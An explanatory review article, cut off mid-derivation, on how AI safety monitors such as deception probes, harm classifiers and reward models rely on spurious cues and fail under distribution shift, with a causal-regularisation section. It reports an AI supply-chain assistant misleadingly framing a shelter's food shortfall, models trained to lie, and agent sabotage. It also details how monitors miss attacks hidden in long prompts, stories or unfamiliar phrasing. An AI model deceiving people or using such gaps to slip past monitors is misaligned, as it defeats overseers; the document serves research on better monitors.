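# Causal regularisation for safety monitors: can penalising spurious inputs keep classifiers reliable under distribution shift?

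## What is a safety monitor, and what makes an input spurious?

A safety monitor is a classifier that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal activations and flags harmful or deceptive behaviour. AI companies run monitors alongside their language models because training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not stop every attack. A monitor learns from labelled examples, and it can come to depend on a feature that correlates with the label in those examples but not in later conversations. Researchers call such a feature a spurious cue. Causal regularisation and related methods try to keep a classifier reliable when conditions change by adding a term to the training procedure that penalises dependence on spurious cues.

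### Three kinds of monitor

The most familiar kind of safety monitor is a text classifier, which reads the user's request, the model's answer or both and predicts whether the text is harmful. Anthropic at first used separate classifiers for requests and answers, according to its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Testers got harmful answers through by having the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which looks innocent to a classifier that reads only the answer, and the company moved to a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request. The correct prediction also depends on which text the classifier judges. A request for arson techniques is harmful, as *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) points out, but the answer is safe if the model refuses or explains how investigators examine a fire. An innocent question can also draw a harmful answer from an over-eager model.

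Using a second large model to read every conversation can double the cost of running the first. A probe costs far less because it is a small classifier, usually linear, whose input is the language model's activations, the vectors of numbers that the model already computes at each layer as it processes text. The simplest probe multiplies the activation vector of each token (a word or piece of a word) by a list of learned weights, averages the results and raises a flag if the average passes a threshold. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes for six targets, including false statements, sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts built to defeat a model's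 safeguards).

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number for the quality of the response. Developers fit it to comparisons in which a person or an automated judge has marked one response as better than another. Training adjusts the score $r$ so that

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

matches those choices, where $x$ is the prompt and $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the judge preferred the first response. Reward models mostly serve to train language models, but developers also use them as judges that filter data or pick the best of several answers. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, devote 450 of 1,865 prompts to safety, which for them means judging when a model should comply and when it should refuse. One caution applies to this use. Only differences between scores enter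 the formula, so adding ten to every score would change nothing, and a threshold on the raw score has no fixed meaning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that safety gating may therefore need an extra step that converts scores into probabilities.

### A deception monitor

Suppose a developer wants to train a monitor to detect deception. The quickest way to get deceptive answers for training is to tell a model to lie. The developer asks the model the same questions under two system prompts (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), one telling it to be honest and the other telling it to lie. In the resulting data, every deceptive answer follows an instruction to lie, and no honest answer does.

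Real datasets come close to this. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) calls pairs of honest and deceptive instructions the standard training data for deception probes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight published probes. In the training data of two of them, the same factual statements appear under both instructions, so the instruction is the only difference between "honest" and "deceptive" examples. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) took the labels of its instructed examples directly from the system prompt.

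When deployed models lie, they usually haven't been told to. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a model acting as a supply-chain assistant, whose records showed that a refugee shelter had received 60% of the food it was due. The model opened its report with the good news that it was meeting 82% of its commitments, though nobody had told it to mislead. The paper's detector was almost perfect on instructed lies but barely detected uninstructed ones like this.

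### Why ordinary training uses the instruction

Write $X$ for the covariates, the input variables available to the classifier, and $Y$ for the target, here 1 for a deceptive answer and 0 for an honest one. A loss function $\ell$ measures how wrong a prediction $f(x)$ is. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, charges the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, picks the classifier with the smallest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

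$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big).$$

The formula has no term for why a feature is correlated with the label, so training gives weight to any feature that lowers the average loss.

An invented example shows how strongly training favours relying on the instruction. Suppose the wording of an answer supports a guess about deception that is right 80% of the time. A classifier that states 80% confidence in that guess has an average loss of $-(0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 0.50$. A classifier that checks only for the instruction is right every time, so training can push its loss towards zero, and using the wording as well would not make it more accurate.

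More data of the same kind would not help. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, uses the term "perfect aliasing" for two labels that agree on every training example. The fitting procedure receives identical input whichever label the developer has in mind, so a "deception probe" and an "instruction probe" are one and the same fitted probe, and a held-out test from the same source cannot tell them apart either. Jayabahu works this out in a game where a model should tell a secret bit truthfully to an ally and report its opposite to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer coincide. With rivals they are opposites, and so if a probe fitted on allies has an AUROC of 0.1 on rivals as a detector of truth, it has exactly 0.9 as a detector of the prescribed answer. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5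 is chance.)

Aliasing can also be partial. If the two instructions are equally common, the label "told to lie" agrees with the label "lied" at the rate

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\big],$$

where each $d$ is the share of answers that are lies under that instruction. A model that lies in 2% of cases when told to be honest and in 90% when told to lie gives an agreement of 94%. The other 6% of examples are the only ones that separate deception from the instruction, and they do so only if someone labels answers by what the model did.

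A classifier that relies on a spurious input can fail when conditions change. An environment $e$ is a set of data gathered under one set of conditions, with its own joint distribution $P^e(X,Y)$ of inputs and target. A classifier's risk is its expected loss in an environment, $R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P^e}[\ell(f(x),y)]$. Distribution shift means that the deployment data follow a different distribution from the training data. In the running example, the training environment contains many instructions to lie and the deployment environment contains none, so a classifier that checks for the instruction gives every deployed answer the same score. If 5 answers in 100 are lies, its accuracy is 95%, but its AUROC is 0.5 and it detects none of the lies. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, state the goal of robust training as minimising the risk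 in the worst environment, $\min_f \max_e R^e(f)$, whereas ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training data.

### Three origins of a spurious cue

A causal graph shows which variables influence which. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another stands for a direct influence. The node at the tail is the parent and the node at the head is the child. For the deception monitor a small graph will do:

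```
incentive → deception ← instruction → trace in the activations
            deception → wording of the answer
```

Deception has two direct causes here, an instruction to lie and an incentive, meaning some feature of the situation that makes lying advantageous. Deception in turn affects the wording. Changing either cause from outside changes how often the model lies, but editing the wording afterwards does not undo the lie. The "trace" is the part of the activations that only records which words are in the prompt.

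A task is anti-causal when the target causes the inputs, as an illness causes symptoms. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with tasks where the text causes the label, such as predicting how many readers will vote a product review helpful. Grunenwald and colleagues adopt these terms and distinguish three ways a spurious cue can arise, all of which could affect the deception monitor at once.

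**The label produces the cue.** A lie told on instruction is often a flatly false statement, because the question was simple and factual. Flat falsehood is then an effect of deception and predicts it well in training. The uninstructed lies that Hollinsworth and colleagues examined misled by omission, euphemism and selective framing. Deception still affects the wording in deployment, but in a different way.

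An input can be spurious because it shares a common cause, which statisticians call a confounder, with the label. For example, an instruction to lie causes the deceptive answer and also leaves a trace in the model's activations. A probe can score perfectly by reading that trace, even though the trace does not make the model lie. Veitch and colleagues give an example in which people who review books are more positive than people who review clothes, and book buyers also give more "helpful" votes. Praise then predicts helpfulness without causing it.

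**Selection can make the two labels match.** Selection is a condition that decides which examples enter the data. Models told to lie sometimes tell the truth, and a developer may well discard those answers as failed examples, along with any lies told under the honest instruction. These are the 6% from above, the only examples on which the two labels differ. von Klinski and colleagues had this problem in a dataset of models playing characters such as flat-earthers. They kept a question only if the default assistant answered it correctly and the character clearly contradicted the facts. As a result, the system prompt predicted the label perfectly. When they noticed this, they built a second version with both the correct and the false answer under the character's prompt.

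In reward models, the origin of a spurious correlation is harder to settle. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer responses are over-represented among the preferred ones, and reward models learn length as a proxy for quality. Careful writers may produce text that is both better and longer, which would make care a confounder. Or annotators may simply like length. In that case, length is a parent of the label, which records the annotator's choice, but not of quality, which the developer wanted to predict.

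### Non-causal is not the same as unstable

Writers use "spurious" in two senses: an input that is not a causal parent of the target, or one whose relation to the target changes from one environment to another. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) presents the second sense as an alternative for the common case where nobody can write down the full causal graph. Under this definition, a correlation is causal if it holds in both training and test data, and spurious otherwise.

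Many methods treat the two senses as one. *Stable Prediction via Leveraging Seed Variable* (2020) splits the inputs into causal and non-causal variables and looks for stable predictions only among the causal ones. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) state the assumption explicitly in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. They suppose that the link from factuality and relevance to the true reward would stay the same if other people wrote and labelled the answers, whereas correlations with length or formatting might change.

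If nothing interferes with the target's mechanism, the distribution of the target given all its parents (its direct causes) stays the same under any change elsewhere in the causal graph. *Continuous Invariance Learning* (2023) illustrates this with an example that has four inputs and three environments, and explicitly rules out interventions on the target. Two of the inputs keep their joint relation to the target even when interventions change those inputs, while the other two inputs' relations to the target shift between environments.

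But a child of the target can be a stable predictor. *Learning Robust Models Using The Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2020) considers a noisy measurement of the target, which is an effect that a classifier should still use as long as the measuring device works identically everywhere. For deception, the device might be a follow-up question, "Did you lie?", with a probe on the activations at the model's reply. One of the eight probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested works this way. Whether the device works identically everywhere has to be tested, but being an effect of the target is not a reason to discard the measurement.

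A causal parent can also be an unreliable input, as the instruction to lie is in the running example. Suppose the model lies in 90% of cases when told to, in 20% when it has an incentive but no instruction, and in 2% otherwise. In training data without incentives, the rate of uninstructed lies is 2%. In a deployment where half the conversations contain an incentive, it is 11%. The rate rises because the training data left out the other parent, the incentive, and not because any mechanism changed. Mechanisms do change too. If the developer releases a new version of the model that refuses to lie on command, even a classifier with access to both parents goes wrong. A method that removed everything except causal parents would still keep the instruction, the input that makes this monitor fail.

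Whether to remove it depends on the monitor's purpose. Veitch and colleagues let the analyst decide which dependencies count as spurious, and a monitor built to catch operators who order a model to lie ought to use the instruction. Removal can also hurt performance. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes methods for stable prediction as deleting arrows from the graph, and shows that a predictor that keeps an unstable arrow can do better in environments close to the training one.

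The penalties target different senses of "spurious". Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) favours features on which one classifier is optimal in every training environment, so it selects for stability and allows a reliable child of the label. Causal regularisation penalises the difference in a predictor's risk between two environments. It is meant to favour the causal parents, but it measures instability. Penalties for counterfactual invariance use an attribute that the developer has named as irrelevant, and encourage predictions that stay the same when only that attribute changes. Under IRM, the deception monitor could keep using the follow-up question but would have to stop using the instruction, provided that one of the training environments contained lies that nobody had asked for.

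## Do current monitors rely on spurious cues?

Many current monitors rely on spurious cues, and the best evidence comes from experiments that reverse a cue. A low score on new data shows that a monitor fails there but not why. Testing whether a deception probe relies on the instruction to lie requires examples in which the model is told to lie but answers honestly, and others in which it lies without being told to. A probe that relies on the instruction will rank these examples backwards and have an AUROC below 0.5, whereas one that has merely lost the signal will score about 0.5.

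### Lie detectors under role-play

Von Klinski and colleagues ran the most thorough tests of this kind, examining whether lie detectors flag falsehoods that a model states in character. They wrote system prompts for 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts: five from the present day (such as a flat-earther), five from fiction (such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*) and five from history (such as a medieval physician). The prompts described the personas without telling the model what to answer. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once in character and once as the default assistant, for a total of 8,916 responses.

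An answer counts as a lie here if it contradicts what the default assistant says when it has no incentive to lie. This can include sincere falsehoods, such as a flat-earther's claims, which are not lies by everyday standards. The researchers chose this definition for safety reasons, since the user reads the same falsehood whether or not it is sincere.

Most of the eight published probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama when each answer appeared under the prompt that produced it, but in that setup the prompt reveals the label. Another version puts both answers under the persona's prompt, so the assistant's true answer about the Moon landing appears as if the conspiracy theorist had given it. On that version, a probe trained on statements under honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.862 to 0.438. The probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328,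 so it ranked the false answer as more honest than the true one in about two-thirds of pairs.

Inserting an answer that the model did not write might itself lower a probe's score. As a control, the researchers inserted both answers under the default assistant's prompt, and the same two probes scored 0.819 and 0.991. The persona prompt must therefore account for most of the drop.

Under that prompt, the true answer is improbable and goes against the instructions. Normally, the true answer is consistent with the instructions and more probable than the false one, as it was in 83% of pairs in the original data. Three further test sets examine such cues one at a time, making each conflict with the truth.

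- **Likelihood.** The conversation is a quiz that awards a point for each wrong answer. After 16 rounds, the model finds the false answer more probable than the true one in every test pair.
- **Persona belief.** The system prompt states that a character named Nora privately believes 7 × 6 to be 13, and adds that the reply may agree or disagree with Nora.
- **Instruction compliance.** The system prompt demands a number in square brackets. The true answer comes in round brackets and the false one in square brackets. Other examples swap the two, so a preference for one kind of bracket cannot explain the result.

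AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B, where 1 means that the probe always ranks the true answer as more honest:

| What the probe was trained on | Own prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Statements under honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
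| Characters with a reason to lie or not | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe, with forced false answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the table's compliance column, all but one of the older probes scored below chance, so they tended to rate a false statement that followed instructions as more honest than a true one that disobeyed them. The exception scored 0.956 on compliance but ranked every pair backwards on the persona belief test.

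Compliance cannot fully explain the role-play failures, though. The probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt has the worst compliance score in the table, 0.032, yet its results barely changed under the shared persona prompt, where answering truthfully also means disobeying. Perhaps obeying a formatting rule and staying in character affect the activations differently. Von Klinski and colleagues say only that the cues explain the failures "at least partly", which seems right.

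### Training against the cue

The new probe in the last row is an ordinary linear classifier with different training data. Two thirds of the data are plain statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, in affirmative and negated forms. In the remaining third, following the instruction means giving the false answer. For example, the system prompt might tell the model always to answer "No", and the user then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. Both "Yes" and "No" go into the training set, with "Yes" labelled as honest, even though the model gives "No" more than 99% of the probability shared between the two.

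The perfect scores on the cue tests are expected, as the researchers acknowledge, because they built the training data to break those same correlations. The 0.976 under the shared persona prompt is better evidence, since the training data contain no personas. In an ablation, the gain also appears to come from the forced answers. Without them, the probe is the one in the table's first row. Adding them only for cities and Spanish words, not chemical symbols, raised its score under the shared prompt from 0.885 to 0.975 and its compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000.

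On the Gemma models, the new probe scored 0.900 and 0.988 under the shared prompt. It did worst on fictional characters, with a low of 0.693 for a Harry Potter wizard on Gemma 3. The paper's most awkward result was on Gemma 4, where the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three cue tests, with scores of 1.000, 1.000 and 0.990, but scored 0.171 under the shared persona prompt. The probe must be relying on some other cue, so passing tests for every cue researchers have thought of does not rule out reliance on others.

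Jayabahu applied a similar remedy in the game with allies and rivals, where a Gemma 2 model had learned from rewards to lie to every rival. A truth probe fitted only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on rivals, and one fitted on both kinds scored 1.000. The second probe had about twice as many training examples. The secret bit was also in the prompt, so the probe may have detected a stored copy of it. Even so, the result rules out the possibility that the first probe scored 0.006 because the model had stopped representing the truth.

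### Monitors for harmful requests

Spurious cues also affect monitors for dangerous requests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the final-layer activations of seven open models to separate malicious prompts from benign ones. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but the probes caught between 0% and 43% of malicious prompts from two other collections, HarmBench and AdvBench.

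Those two collections contain only malicious prompts, so the figures are detection rates at a fixed threshold. A probe that still ranked malicious prompts above benign ones, but gave everything in the new collections a lower score, would also have very low detection rates. The collapse matters to anyone who deploys the probe unchanged, but it does not show that the probe relies on a spurious cue.

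The experiments on wording test more directly whether monitors rely on spurious cues. A simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the original datasets, so surface features are enough to separate most malicious prompts from benign ones. To find out whether the probes use such features, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content of each malicious prompt but keep the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original prompts classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless rewrites as benign. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites, changing the phrasing but not the harmless content, the share classified as benign rose to between 83% and 100%. For Llama 3.1 8B on AdvBench, it rose from 21% to 96%.

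These two results are strong evidence that the probes depend on how a request is phrased. Since all the paraphrases were harmless, the results don't show how the probes handle dangerous requests in unfamiliar phrasing, although the low detection rates on HarmBench and AdvBench are a bad sign. Single words also affect the probes, which raised false alarms 40% to 80% of the time on innocent questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

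Probing a different layer or using a small neural network instead of a linear classifier made little difference. The language models do have the relevant knowledge. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them directly whether a prompt was safe, the models answered correctly at least 96% of the time on every dataset tested.

The spurious cue can be even cruder in detecting prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an AI agent reads. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that position in the conversation and text lengths alone, without any access to the model, gave an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard evaluation. They then added two kinds of matched harmless cases to the training data, the same conversations without the injection and harmless text formatted like an injection.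 Across six models, in applications that the training data covered, false alarms fell from 41–80% to 4–27% on conversations without an injection and from 92–98% to 3–16% on harmless text formatted like one. Only the training data had changed, so the original data must have caused most of those false alarms. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but the share of attacks the probes caught depended on the model and on how the threshold was set.

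Text classifiers may also learn spurious cues from their training data. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) counted the labels in WildGuardMix, a dataset for training classifiers that assess a model's answers. Of its 21,286 answers to harmful prompts, 10,651 are refusals, all labelled "unharmful". In a second dataset, 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled "harmful". A classifier trained on such data could learn to treat the wording of a refusal as a sign of safety, and so miss an answer that opens with an apology and then gives the harmful instructions. A separate test is needed to establish whether a particular classifier relies on this cue.

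### One deception probe or several

A deception probe can also fail because "deception" covers several things. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, varied a method that trains probes on the same factual statements under honest and deceptive instructions. The method leaves out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe cannot detect whether the statement turns out to be true.

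Across 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, the choice of system prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, while the layer explained 2.7% and the set of facts 2.5%. The researchers conclude that these probes detect the intent to deceive rather than particular content. But the results fit equally well with the probes detecting only a trace of the prompt's wording. The prompt is the only thing that differs between the two classes, so its wording would matter most in that case too.

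They then wrote a pair of prompts for each of 16 types of deception, such as evasion, concealment and lying under pressure, and compared the resulting probes on ten datasets. The standard probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation data, reached 0.721, and choosing the best of the matched probes for each dataset gave 0.797. The largest improvement came on questions where the model is under pressure to contradict facts it knows. On these, the standard probe scored 0.374, which is below chance, and the probe for lying under pressure scored 0.697.

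The 0.108 gain is optimistic because the researchers picked each winner by its score on the same dataset, and the best of 16 attempts will look good partly by luck. Two checks suggest that luck doesn't explain all of the gain. When they split each dataset in half, the winner on one half also came first on the other 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also generated a new dataset for each type of deception, and there the matched probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among the top three in only 8. Knowing the type of deception in advance therefore helps, but less reliably than this gain implies.

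Some of the standard probe's errors seem to come from a spurious cue. It flagged harmless fiction as deceptive, as well as a truthful answer from a model prompted to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may classify a truthful answer as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The Boeing answer is only one example, but it matches the compliance results on Llama.

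*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) reports a more extreme reversal. It trained probes on 1,000 examples of ordinary lies and tested them on a model that falsely denied knowing how to do something hazardous. On Mistral Small 3.1, five kinds of probe scored between 0.12 and 0.19. Probes trained on half of the false-denial dataset scored 0.94 to 0.95 on the other half, so the activations do separate false denials from honest answers, though perhaps through a cue peculiar to that dataset. The reversal was much weaker on Gemma 2 27B, where scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.54.

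Compliance might also explain this case, since safety training encourages denials, but the experiment did not test that. More varied training data did not solve the problem either. A mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was not the best training set for any of the four test datasets. However, the differences are reported without significance tests, and a limit of 1,000 examples leaves few for each type of lie.

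### Long inputs

Some failures involve no spurious cue at all. The clearest example comes from the probes that Kramár and colleagues built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of them on short prompts, set the thresholds on short prompts as well, and then measured errors under several kinds of shift. All figures are percentages:

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long-prompt attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | False alarms on innocent security questions |
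|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 11.4 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 | 10.1 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 | 7.0 |
| Attention probe, highest window average | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 14.1 |

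The linear probe missed almost every attack in a long prompt, and its averaging of token scores is enough to explain this. If a harmful request takes up 900 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, those tokens get a thousandth of the weight in the average, however high they score. An attention probe learns how to weight the tokens instead of counting them equally, but it still spreads the weight over the whole prompt.

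Either of two changes fixed the problem. Training on long prompts reduced the misses to 1.3%, at 22 times the training cost. Averaging over windows of ten tokens and keeping the highest result reduced them to 3.0% with training on short prompts only. A causal penalty would have no spurious input to remove here, because the probe already gives weight to the right feature and then dilutes it. Taking the maximum can cause false alarms, however. One variant that kept only the highest-scoring token for each attention head caught every attack in long prompts, but also flagged 44% of long harmless prompts.

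The other columns are harder to interpret. The windowed probe missed 26% of the attacks that build up over several turns, even though its training data included multi-turn conversations, and 42% of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. It might depend on the typical wording of an attack, or the harmful intent might be harder to find in these cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed a fair share of them too. The windowed probe also flagged 6.7% of innocent security questions but only 0.7% of ordinary short requests. This difference could come from dependence on security vocabulary or from the real similarity between attacking a system and defending it.

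### Doubtful labels

Sometimes a monitor appears to fail because the test data are mislabelled. To study lies that the prompt doesn't ask for, researchers use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to behave badly in some way. A model trained to say that the sky is green may be lying when it says so, but it may instead have come to believe it or have learned the sentence as a reflex. In the last two cases, a detector that correctly reports no lie is marked wrong. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of published model organisms and found little evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about.

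Researchers trained 13 models to lie, each of which reveals its actual belief in its written reasoning. One privately reasons that the user is female and chooses feminine word forms when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. On models prompted to lie, two probes and a detector based on the model's output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85. On the models trained to lie, it was 0.50 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance.

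Better labels did not fix the detectors. This would be expected if they had relied on the instruction to lie, which the trained models' prompts did not contain. But training a model to lie also changes its activations in other ways, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the instruction.

A much larger training set seems to help. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, balanced between honest and false answers and controlled for length and number of messages. In most of them, a user asks a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and both "Yes" and "No" appear after honest and deceptive answers, so a probe can't predict the label from either the first answer or the word "Yes" alone. Probes trained on these data worked well on the kind of hidden-goal test where Cooney and colleagues had found probes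 ineffective. In one evaluation, they distinguished a model's true hidden goal from other goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997.

The probes also did well at detecting sabotage by AI agents, with an AUROC of 0.987 on a set of simulated tasks, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The saboteurs were following an instruction, so the probe could in principle have detected the instruction rather than the sabotage. The scoring partly guards against this because it counts an agent's steps before the sabotage begins as innocent. The instruction is already in the prompt at those steps, so a probe that detected only the instruction would wrongly flag them. But the innocent class also includes whole episodes without any such instruction, and detecting the instruction would still help a probe distinguish those from sabotage.

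Performance on the sabotage task rose with the number of training examples. The balanced data cannot explain all of the probes' performance, because they were also more complex than a linear classifier, and the strongest read six layers and many tokens at once. The probes target only statements that the model believes to be false, which excludes deception through misleading truths, such as when the supply-chain assistant presented meeting 82% of its commitments as good news.

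## How does causal regularisation work?

Three papers are titled *Causal Regularization*, and each proposes a different penalty. Only the latest compares a predictor's risk in two environments.

### Three penalties with the same name

Bahadori, Chalupka and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Regularization*, modified lasso regression, which adds the absolute size of every weight to the training loss and so sets the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero. In their version, the cost of a weight depends on how likely the input is to be non-causal:

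$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell(w; x_j, y_j) + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i\,|w_i|, \qquad c_i = P(X_i \text{ does not cause } Y).$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A likely cause incurs almost no penalty, while a doubtful input has to improve the predictions enough to outweigh its penalty. A neural network estimates each probability $c_i$ from the joint distribution of one input and the target. The researchers trained this network on synthetic data from known causal graphs, assuming that the distribution of a cause carries no information about the mechanism that produces its effect.

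In one test, models predicted heart failure from 17,081 kinds of medical code. The new penalty reached an AUROC of 0.829, the same as ordinary lasso, whereas discarding in advance every code that the network classified as non-causal lowered it to 0.728. A clinician who did not know which method had picked which codes also rated the new penalty's top codes as more causal. The test patients came from the same source as the training patients, so these results are not evidence of robustness to distribution shift. The method also depends on the accuracy of its causality detector. Bahadori and colleagues prove that, in a simple case with two inputs, a detector no better than chance makes the penalty equivalent to an ordinary one.

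Janzing, in *Causal Regularization* (2019), left the standard penalties as they were and found a new use for them. Suppose that $Y = Xa + E$, where a hidden common cause makes the error $E$ correlate with the inputs. Least squares then returns $a + \Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\Sigma_{XE}$ instead of the causal weights $a$, however much data it has. (The matrices are the covariances of the inputs with each other and with the error.) Overfitting to a small sample adds an error of the same form, and in the model of confounding that Janzing constructs, the two errors have the same probability distribution. A penalty that reduces one should therefore reduce the other, which is a reason to keep it even with unlimited data:

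$$\hat a_\lambda = \arg\min_{a'} \; \mathrm{Var}(Y - Xa') + \lambda\,\lVert a'\rVert_2^2 .$$

This is ridge regression. Replacing the squared length with the sum of absolute weights gives the lasso version.

Cross-validation cannot choose $\lambda$ here because it measures how well a model predicts held-out data from the same distribution, and with unlimited data the best choice for that purpose is no penalty. Janzing instead estimates the strength of the confounding from the direction of the least-squares weights, then increases $\lambda$ until the weights have shrunk to the estimated length of $a$. He tested this on the taste of red wine, removing alcohol from the list of ingredients to create confounding. The relative error fell from about 0.8 to 0.45 with ridge and 0.35 with lasso.

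Janzing describes the confounding model as "hand-tuned", and later work shows that the best penalty depends heavily on it. In *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning*, Chennuru Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues (2022) proved that ridge regression needs a stronger penalty for causal learning than for prediction if the causal effect and the confounding are independent. If the confounding masks part of the causal effect, the best penalty for causal learning is weaker than for prediction and can even be negative. A developer with data from one environment cannot directly observe which case applies.

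Kania and Wit (2022), in *Causal Regularization*, need no causality detector and no estimate of confounding. What they need is a second environment. Write $R_0(\beta)$ for the risk of a linear predictor with weights $\beta$ in a reference environment, and $R_A(\beta)$ for its risk in an environment where something has shifted the inputs. Their objective combines the sum and the difference of the two:

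$$\beta_\lambda = \arg\min_\beta \; \tfrac{1}{2}R_+(\beta) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}R_\Delta(\beta), \qquad R_+ = R_A + R_0, \quad R_\Delta = R_A - R_0 .$$

The pooled risk $R_+$ measures overall accuracy, and the risk difference $R_\Delta$ measures how much worse the predictor does after the shift. Of the three methods, only this one uses a change in conditions to identify unreliable inputs.

### Why the risk difference points to the causes

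The derivation starts from a linear model in which every variable is a weighted sum of its causal parents plus noise:

$$\begin{pmatrix} Y \\ X \end{pmatrix} = B\begin{pmatrix} Y \\ X \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} \varepsilon_Y \\ \varepsilon_X \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ A \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $B$ holds the causal weights and is the same in both environments. The random vector $A$ is the shift that the environment adds to the covariates, and it is zero in the reference environment. Shifts spread along the arrows of the causal graph, so a shift in a parent of $Y$ also changes $Y$ and everything that $Y$ influences. The 0 above $A$ means that the environment never changes the target directly, which is an important assumption.

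The noise has mean zero, has the same distribution in both environments, and is uncorrelated with $A$. Its components may correlate with one another, which allows for hidden common causes that behave the same way in both environments.

The row for the target reads $Y = \beta_{PA}^\top X + \varepsilon_Y$, where $\beta_{PA}$ gives each parent its causal weight and every other covariate a weight of zero. A predictor with exactly these weights has the residual

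$$Y - \beta_{PA}^\top X = \varepsilon_Y ,$$

which does not contain $A$. Its risk is the variance of $\varepsilon_Y$ in every environment, however large the shift.

With any other weights, part of the shift reaches the residual. Because the model is linear, the residual is then a noise term plus $w^\top A$, where the vector $w$ depends on $\beta$ and is zero only at $\beta_{PA}$. The shift and the noise do not correlate, so their contributions to the expected squared error add up:

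$$R_A(\beta) = R_0(\beta) + \mathbb{E}\big[(w^\top A)^2\big], \qquad\text{hence}\qquad R_\Delta(\beta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(w^\top A)^2\big] \ge 0 .$$

The risk difference is therefore exactly the part of the error that comes from the shift. It is zero for the causal weights, and if the shift affects every covariate in its own way, it is positive for all others. Kania and Wit write it as a quadratic function centred on the causal weights,

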